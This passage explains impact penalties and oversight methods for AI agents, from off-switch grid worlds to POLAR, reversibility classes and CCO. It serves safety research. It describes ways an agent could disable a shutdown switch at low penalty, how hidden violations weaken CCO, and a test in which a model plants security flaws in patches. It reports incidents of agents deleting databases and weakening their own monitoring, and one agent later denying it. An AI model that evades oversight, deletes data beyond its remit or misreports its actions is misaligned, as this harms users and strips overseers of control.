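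Krakovna's group averages over all later moments, which gives almost the same penalty, 249, because an agent that does nothing still runs for one more step. The two kinds of rollout differ more when the shutdown is further away. Turner and colleagues found that rollout length made no difference as long as the rollout covered the relevant events. If the shutdown is 1,000 steps away, a nine-step rollout ends before it, and averaging gives a penalty of only 4.5 for preventing it.

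Uncertainty about the shutdown lowers the penalty in a similar way. In his 2018 essay, Turner describes an agent whose three auxiliary goals are to be in the left, center or right square. It expects a person to switch it off with a probability of 95%. Disabling the switch raises its chance of achieving each goal by 0.95. Turner divides this by the impact of a small reference action, set at 0.5, for a scaled penalty of 1.9. The task can never be worth more than 1, so the agent leaves the switch alone. If the agent switches itself off, it loses its 5% chance of staying on, for a scaled penalty of 0.1. Turner wanted both penalties so that the agent would neither resist a shutdown nor cause one.

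If the agent puts the chance of a shutdown at only 0.1%, the penalty for disabling the switch is 0.002. When it sees the person reach for the switch, the baseline changes and the penalty rises to about 1.9. The agent in Turner's example has no reason to disable the switch before then, since it is already where its task requires. But an agent that expected to need the switch out of the way later could disable it while nobody was planning a shutdown, at about a thousandth of the penalty.

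### The same switch as an obstacle

In 2018 Krakovna objected that this grid world has two interpretations. The switch could be a signal from a supervisor, which the agent should leave alone, or just an obstacle that happens to stop the agent, which it should disable. The states and moves are the same in both cases, so the penalty is the same. She concluded that the agent needs more information about where the obstacle comes from, which the grid world doesn't provide.

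Turner answered that designers could raise the amount of impact they allow until the agent gets past the obstacle. But disabling the off-switch incurs the same penalty, so an allowance that lets the agent past the obstacle would also let it disable the switch.

The two researchers also disagreed about what such a penalty is for. Krakovna thought that penalizing gains in power gave up too much for the ability to switch an agent off, and wanted to look for a specialized technique first. She argued that people will ultimately build advanced AI to have a large beneficial impact, so low impact is the wrong aim. Turner was pleased that his agent would not go far to improve itself. He had in mind AI systems that answer technical questions and help researchers solve alignment problems, which he thought would be much easier to handle without an incentive to survive.

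### The own-goal penalty's only test

The own-goal penalty counts only gains, so it should suit this case well. Turner reported one test of it, in the off-switch world. The agent with this penalty disabled the switch only at weights of 0.125 or lower, whereas the sample-goals agent without rollouts disabled it at any weight up to 1.

The penalty's formula suggests that this result depends little on the switch. As in the four-state room, the agent's best action has a penalty of about the full weight, however much ability it adds. Disabling the switch is the first step of the best plan, so it has the same penalty as each ordinary step toward the goal except the last, which has none. If about eight steps have the full penalty, they cancel the reward of 1 at a weight of 1/8, or 0.125. The threshold therefore probably depends on the length of the route. An agent with an equally distant goal and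 no off-switch would stay where it was at the same weights.

Krakovna proposed a better test, in which an agent can put a strawberry on a plate without taking over the world, do so while taking over the world, or do nothing. The agent passes if it chooses the harmless plan at some penalty weight, instead of switching straight from the takeover to doing nothing as the weight rises. The off-switch world can't test this because it has no harmless way to finish the task.

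### Three ways to make paperclips

Turner based the own-goal penalty on the idea that an agent should pursue its goal without becoming more able to pursue it. Shah said he didn't know what this meant. To explain, Turner imagined telling Shah, as the manager of a factory, to make a lot of paperclips this month but threatening to fire him if he increased production capacity or upgraded the machines. He then compared three plans:

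- make ten paperclips a day;
- make ten paperclips a day, but also take over the planet and control a company that could make millions a day and never does;
- take over the planet and make millions of paperclips a day.

Suppose the takeover would allow a million paperclips a day, and the discount factor is 0.996 per day. The agent's attainable utility is 2,500 without the takeover and 250 million with it, whether or not the company ever uses its capacity. A penalty on gains is therefore much larger for both takeovers than for ordinary work. A penalty on losses alone may be zero for all three plans, if the agent can still do everything after the takeover that it could do before.

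Shah replied that the analogy works only because it names things he already understands, such as upgrading machines. He was unsure whether repairing a broken machine, buying a new factory, making employees work longer hours, finding steel that causes fewer defects, or using propaganda to get people to hand over their paperclips would count as increasing capacity. He also asked what it would mean to try to cure cancer without becoming more able to cure it. He argued that to pursue a goal over time, an agent has to do things now that let it achieve more later. The only exception he saw was an action that brings immediate reward, and he said an agent limited to those would be useless.

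The broken machine shows how much of this difficulty comes from the baseline. Suppose the repair takes a day. The agent will have an attainable utility of 2,500 tomorrow if it repairs the machine today, and 2,490 if it waits a day. The own-goal formula divides this gain of 10 by the 9.96 the agent loses by waiting, so the penalty for the repair is slightly more than the full penalty weight.

In his reply to Shah, Turner allowed the manager to prevent problems as long as capacity didn't rise above its starting level. This compares capacity with the starting state, whereas the formula compares acting with waiting. With the starting state as the baseline, the repair would have no penalty. But if the owner then bought a second machine, the agent would be penalized for the extra capacity and have a reason to break the new machine, so the interference problem would return.

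Neither baseline resolves the rest of Shah's list. Better steel, longer hours and a new factory all raise the number of paperclips the agent can make, and the penalty depends only on the size of the increase. An improvement the owner would welcome can get a larger penalty than one the agent achieves by mistreating the staff. Turner called Shah's questions good and put off a full answer, but he still thought there was a natural concept behind his examples.

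In the online essay *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, Stuart Armstrong adds that an agent's ability to delegate to other systems weakens own-power penalties more than it weakens relative reachability. Own-power penalties are meant to limit the agent's power, while relative reachability is meant to keep states within the agent's reach.

### A separate goal for the switch

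All the penalties so far are meant to protect the off-switch through a general measure of ability or reachability. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, protects the switch directly. A corrigible agent lets people correct it or shut it down. Nayebi's agent has five separate goals, in order of priority: to defer to people, to keep the off-switch working, to tell the truth, to have a low impact, and to do its task.

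Nayebi first proves a result for a one-round game. The agent can disable the switch and act, propose an action and wait for a person to approve it, or shut itself off. It scores +1 for deference if it waits and −1 otherwise. The switch goal penalizes any difference between the probability that the switch works after the agent's move and the probability in the baseline. The low-impact goal is a version of the sample-goals penalty for an agent that can't observe everything.

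The agent maximizes a weighted sum of the five scores, with the weights far enough apart that a lower goal can't outweigh a higher one. If the task score lies between −1 and 1 and the smallest low-impact penalty is 0.1, weights of 34, 30, 22, 21 and 1 satisfy Nayebi's conditions. By acting without waiting, the agent would lose 68 on deference and could gain at most 67 (44 + 21 + 2) on truthfulness, low impact and the task together, so it waits.

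The switch goal also avoids the delay problem. If the agent disables the switch, the probability that the switch works falls from 1 to 0 at once, and the agent loses the full weight of 30. The loss is the same whether the shutdown is two steps or 1,000 steps away, and whether the shutdown's probability is 95% or 0.1%. No rollout is necessary. But the designers have to tell the agent what counts as a working switch, which is the kind of information that Krakovna found missing from the grid world.

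Nayebi changed the baseline between versions. The 2025 baseline assumes that the world stays as it was if the agent does nothing. If an engineer disconnects the switch for maintenance, the agent's score falls although it has done nothing, so it has a reason to stop the engineer. The 2026 version uses the stepwise inaction baseline, which includes the maintenance, so the agent would lose points by preventing it.

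Keeping the goals separate doesn't solve the omelette problem. In the example, a low-impact penalty of 0.1 lowers the agent's total by 2.1, while the task can raise it by at most 2. If breaking eggs brings that penalty, the agent prefers any plan without a penalty, even one that produces no omelette. The designers can't solve this by lowering the weight on the low-impact goal, because Nayebi's proof requires that goal to always come before the task.

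The smallest penalty also affects how large the low-impact weight must be. For an agent that can break ten items, random goals gave a loss of only 0.001 for the first break. If that is the smallest penalty, the low-impact weight must be more than 2,000 times the task's weight. Nayebi suggests two ways to handle very small penalties, with opposite effects. One rounds every penalty up to the next multiple of a fixed step. With a step of 0.1, the agent would treat a change of 0.001 as 0.1 and avoid it however valuable the task was. The other ignores penalties below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.1, the agent could break the first item, even the family heirloom, without penalty.

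## The same comparison for AI agents that use software tools

Most of the experiments so far took place in grid worlds or simple games. In 2026, researchers applied versions of both ideas to language-model agents, which act by calling software tools, such as functions that edit a file, query a database or pay a customer. Doing nothing is easier to define for these agents than for a robot carrying a heavy box, because it means not making the call.

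### Undoing a tool call

The world-state idea becomes a rating of how easily a tool call can be undone. Waghmare and Sufi (2026) sort calls into five reversibility classes in *Can You Undo It?* and cite relative reachability as a forerunner.

| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | Nothing, because the call changes nothing | Act |
| R1 | The agent restores the earlier state exactly | Act, then notify someone |
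| R2 | A known further action makes up for the change at a limited cost | Ask, or use an approved budget |
| R3 | A person or an outside process has to help; changes to access, credentials or availability also belong here | Ask every time |
| R4 | Nothing can undo the change or make up for it | Never act alone |

R1 requires that the earlier state is on record, that the agent has the authority to restore it, and that nobody outside has seen the change. A message to outsiders is therefore R4 even if the agent can delete it, because people who have read it will still know what it said. Unrated tools also count as R4.

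Waghmare and Sufi gave draft ratings to 536 tools, rating 333 of them R0 and 115 R4. When Sufi reviewed a sample of 148 with help from an AI, only 75 of the new ratings matched the drafts, and 67 of the other 73 were higher.

The researchers replayed 2,158 recorded agent runs to see which calls the classes would have held for approval. In 29 of them, an attack on the agent had succeeded and the researchers could identify the harmful call. The classes, combined with a rule about leaking data the agent had already read, stopped all 29. Asking before every write stopped 18. In 1,209 ordinary runs, the classes led to 1,904 approval requests, compared with 1,895 for the simpler rule. The whole advantage came from treating web pages as a possible route for leaks. Without that, the classes also stopped 18, so in these runs the reversibility ratings added almost nothing to the simpler rule.

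The classes resemble unreachability more than relative reachability, because they measure only whether someone can get back to the state before the call. They therefore share its main weakness, since deleting a scratch table and deleting every customer record are both R4 if there is no backup. Waghmare and Sufi say that reversibility does not replace a judgment of severity. Both measures are calculated, whereas Waghmare and Sufi drafted the ratings in advance with help from AI. A high rating also leads to a question instead of a deduction from the reward, so there is no weight to tune.

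They encountered a version of the interference problem in their recovery tests. An agent edited a file, a colleague then edited another paragraph, and someone wanted to undo the agent's edit. Restoring the saved copy erased the colleague's work in all four test files. A three-way merge, which uses the saved copy to work out who changed what, removed only the agent's edit. When both had changed the same line, the merge left the file for a person to resolve. The saved copy is the starting-state baseline, while the merge is meant to produce the inaction baseline.

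### POLAR

Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, turn the same question into a number. For each tool that changes something, a person writes down in advance how to undo it. Before a call, POLAR searches these entries for a sequence of steps that would reverse it, and scores each step from 0 to 1:

- An exact inverse scores w, the confidence that the person has in the entry.
- A tool that can reverse its own effect also scores w, as long as a stated condition holds.
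- A step that only compensates scores w × (1 − loss), where the loss stands for something like a cancellation fee.
- Using up something irreplaceable scores 0.
- An effect outside the system, such as a sent email, scores 0.

The whole sequence gets the score of its weakest step, and POLAR blocks the call if the score is below 0.80. With a confidence of 0.95, a loss of 0.1 gives a score of 0.855, so the call goes ahead, while a loss of 0.2 gives 0.76, so POLAR blocks it.

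Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six language models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecom company. Average task reward rose in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and company. The largest gains, between 0.11 and 0.18, came from four of the weaker models on airline tasks. In the shop, reward fell for five of the six models. The tool calls POLAR blocked most often there were returns and exchanges, which customers may legitimately want.

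It is also unclear whether the airline gains have much to do with reversibility. One variant of POLAR accepted only exact inverses. The airline had none, so the variant blocked nearly every change, yet the model it was tested on gained 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version. Task reward doesn't measure how much harm POLAR prevented.

### A penalty weight that adjusts itself

The attainable-utility idea reappears in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, which presents a method called Calibrated Collective Oversight (CCO). At each step, the agent proposes several actions and gives each a usefulness score U. One of them, a₀, is a safe fallback such as doing nothing. A set of overseers, which can be smaller language models, also scores every action. The penalty adds up how far each overseer's score qᵢ for an action differs from its score for the fallback:

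$$\Delta(s,a) = \sum_i \big|q_i(s,a) - q_i(s,a_0)\big|$$

The agent takes the action with the highest U − λΔ. The designers then observe a loss ℓ, which is 1 if the action caused harm and 0 if it didn't (values in between are also possible), and update the weight:

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta\,(\ell_t - \alpha)$$

Here α is the violation rate the designers will accept, and η is the step size. With α at 0.05 and η at 0.3, a violation raises the weight by 0.285 and a safe action lowers it by 0.015. Nineteen safe actions therefore cancel one violation, a rate of one violation in 20 steps.

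The guarantee covers the average loss after any number of steps n:

$$\text{average loss} \le \alpha + \frac{(\bar\lambda - \lambda_0)/\eta + 1}{n}$$

λ₀ is the starting weight, and λ̄ is a weight at which the agent always chooses the fallback. The proof is short. The weight keeps a running total of violations in excess of the accepted rate. Once it reaches λ̄, the agent takes only the fallback, so the weight stops rising, and the excess cannot grow any further. If λ̄ is 3 and the weight starts at 0, the bound for a 5% target is 8.7% after 300 steps and 5.1% after 10,000. It holds for any sequence of situations, even one that an opponent has chosen. But the fallback must never cause harm, every other action must have a penalty above zero, and the designers must be able to see the losses.

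The main test used 300 real software bugs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches for each bug, putting a different amount of effort into each patch. Half the time, the researchers told it to hide a security flaw in the most thorough one. The quickest patch was the fallback. Ten copies of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, reviewed each patch, each seeing only four random files from the project.

| Setting | Flawed patches deployed | Bugs fixed |
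|---|---|---|
| Always the fallback | 0% | 12.0% |
| CCO, 5% target | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| CCO, 10% target | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| CCO, 25% target | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| No penalty | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The method met its targets, but with the 5% target, the agent fixed only slightly more bugs than it would have by always using the quickest patch. Nearly half of the thorough patches had no planted flaw, so reviewers who could tell which ones were flawed would have allowed many more thorough patches.

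In a text adventure game, a 10% target cut ethical violations from 21.5% of steps to 10.9% and lowered the reward from 54 to 49. The fallback was the option that the agent's own model, in a separate call, rated as involving the fewest violations, so the designers already had a way to identify the safest choice.

Only one experiment compares CCO with the original sample-goals penalty (AUP). It uses a grid world in which the risk of harming animals changes with the seasons. Both agents used the same attainable-utility penalty and differed only in whether its weight could change. Both caused harm on about 23% of steps, but the agent with the adjustable weight earned a reward of 70, while the one with the fixed weight earned 62.

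### How far CCO departs from AUP

CCO keeps AUP's comparison with a default action and its sum of absolute differences. It drops the scaling term because the weight adjusts anyway. More importantly, CCO's overseers can score anything. In the software test they scored how suspicious a patch looked, so the penalty, unlike AUP's, didn't measure the agent's power.

This removes the reason for counting gains, which was to discourage agents from escaping control. Suppose ten reviewers give the fallback patch 0.5, a suspicious patch 0.1 and an excellent one 0.9. The suspicious patch and the excellent one then get the same penalty, 4. Penalizing only decreases in the score would fix this.

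Designers also have to recognize harm when it happens, which AUP's random goals did not require. The early experiments used a hidden score to choose the best weight, and CCO needs a similar score while the agent is working.

### Three actions

Suppose an agent manages an online shop's records. It can delete a table that has no backup, create a new administrator account for itself, or refund a customer $50 from a budget of $1,000. If it does none of these, it waits.

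For relative reachability, we describe the shop by whether the table exists, whether the account exists and whether the refund has gone out, which gives eight states. For AUP, we use three goals: looking up records, changing other users' permissions and paying refunds. Full ability at a goal counts as 1, and the discount factor is 0.9. For CCO, three overseers score how well the agent could do each of these right now. Both AUP and CCO count gains as well as losses.

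| Action | Reversibility class | POLAR score | Relative reachability, no discounting | AUP, unscaled | CCO, present ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the table | R4 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Create the account | R3 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Refund $50 | R2 or R3 | 0 or 0.855 | 0 or 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

All of the measures detect the deleted table because, as in the vase case, the agent loses both an ability and a set of reachable states.

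The account is a harder case because the agent can delete it in one step. Relative reachability is therefore 0, and POLAR allows the call if its entries list deletion as an exact inverse. Waghmare and Sufi's classes catch it only because they put every change to access in R3, whether or not the agent can reverse it. That rule is based on power, although the scheme is about reversibility.

AUP does surprisingly badly here. An agent that waits can still create the account at the next step, so its attainable utility for changing permissions is already 0.9, and creating the account now adds only 0.1. With the discount factor of 0.996 that Turner's group used, the gain would be 0.004. AUP missed the disabled off-switch in the grid world because of the same delay, but an inaction rollout doesn't help this time because no shutdown is coming to remove the option. CCO gives the full penalty of 1 because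 its overseers can score the permissions the agent has now instead of those it could obtain. This departure from AUP makes CCO better at detecting power in this case.

The refund's rating depends on who can reverse it. If the shop can charge the customer again at a known cost, the refund is R2, and a POLAR entry with the numbers used earlier gives 0.855. If the customer has to agree, it is R3. If the entry treats the payment as an effect outside the system, POLAR gives the refund 0, the same as the deleted table. *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) also puts deletions and refunds in one category, "destructive", which requires the user's confirmation. The ability scores separate the two clearly, because $50 is only a twentieth of the budget.

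The number of tables the agent deletes also depends on the weight. Suppose there are many tables, deleting each one is worth 1 to the agent, and CCO starts with a weight of 0, a target of 5% and a step size of 0.3. The agent deletes four tables before the weight passes 1. After ten safe steps the weight falls just below 1 and the agent deletes another. From then on it deletes one table every 20 steps, which is the 5% rate the target allows. A target of 0 and a starting weight of 1 would protect every table, and the agent would still pay refunds worth 0.5 to it. But the weight would then be fixed, and someone would have to get it right in advance. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* acknowledges that the method is better suited to controlling a long-run rate of violations than to preventing rare catastrophes.

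### Three incidents

Nobody ran any of these measures on the three incidents below, so the classifications are our own analysis of published accounts.

In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a software company. *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* (Baba Aissa, 2026) reports that three months of customer data disappeared in nine seconds. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus, and the company's founder, Jer Crane, blamed both. The agent apologized afterward, according to *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (Mallett, 2026). *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* (Smith, 2026), a post on a programmers' blog, adds that the agent had found an access key in the company's code and also deleted the backups.

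If Smith is right about the backups, the deletion was R4 and POLAR's score would have been 0. If there had been a backup that only the hosting company could restore, the deletion would have been R3, and a gate would still have required approval first. Relative reachability and AUP would both have measured a large loss. AUP would have given almost no penalty when the agent picked up the key, because the key was in the code and so already within the agent's reach.

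A less well-documented case shows how a measure can fail on a deletion. InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) describes a developer who asked Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to rebuild a test copy of some files. The copy contained 614 folders that pointed to the real files. While clearing it, the agent followed the pointers and deleted 48,218 working files, along with the stored versions that Git, a version-control system, needed to restore them. The account rests on a Reddit post that has since disappeared, and TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* calls the deletion alleged.

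An agent that thinks it is clearing a disposable copy would calculate almost no penalty under relative reachability or AUP. A rating attached to the delete command doesn't depend on what the agent believes, so a gate using that rating would have required confirmation. But if the designers had lowered the rating because Git could restore the files, the rating would have depended on a backup that the same command destroyed.

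The published accounts of the third incident describe no comparable damage. On 20 October 2026, OpenAI described two agents that had weakened safety monitoring during routine coding work. One of them later denied doing so, as ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) also reports. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that OpenAI had seen several other cases of agents starting software with monitoring off. OpenAI did not know whether the agents were following instructions too eagerly or tending to evade oversight.

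The table compares the PocketOS deletion with the weakened monitoring, assuming that the company's backups were gone and that someone could switch the monitoring back on.

| Measure | Deleted database | Weakened monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Reversibility classes | R4 | R3 if monitoring counts as access or availability, otherwise possibly R1 |
| POLAR | 0, blocked | Up to 1, allowed |
| Relative reachability, losses only, no discounting | Large | 0, unless the description includes the missing records |
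| AUP, gains and losses | Large | Small |
| Own-goal penalty | 0, unless losing the data helps the task | 0, unless monitoring hindered the task |
| CCO | Large if an overseer scores access to the data | Large if an overseer scores monitoring |

Monitoring is easy to restore, so measures of reversibility mostly miss the change. But nobody can restore the record of what the agent did while monitoring was off. If the states include whether that record is complete, half of them become unreachable and relative reachability rises to 0.5.

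AUP should do better in principle, because an agent that nobody is watching can do more. But monitoring usually only alerts people. If the agent expects 1% of alerts to lead someone to stop it, switching the alerts off raises its ability by only about 1%. The own-goal penalty depends on why the agents switched off monitoring, which OpenAI didn't know. The penalty would be positive if monitoring got in the way of their work and zero if they switched it off incidentally.

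An overseer in CCO could score monitoring directly, and the penalty for weakening it would then be large whatever the agent's reasons. But CCO needs to observe violations to adjust its weight. If weakened monitoring hides a violation, CCO records a loss of 0. With a 5% target and a step size of 0.3, the weight then falls by 0.015, just as it would after a safe action.
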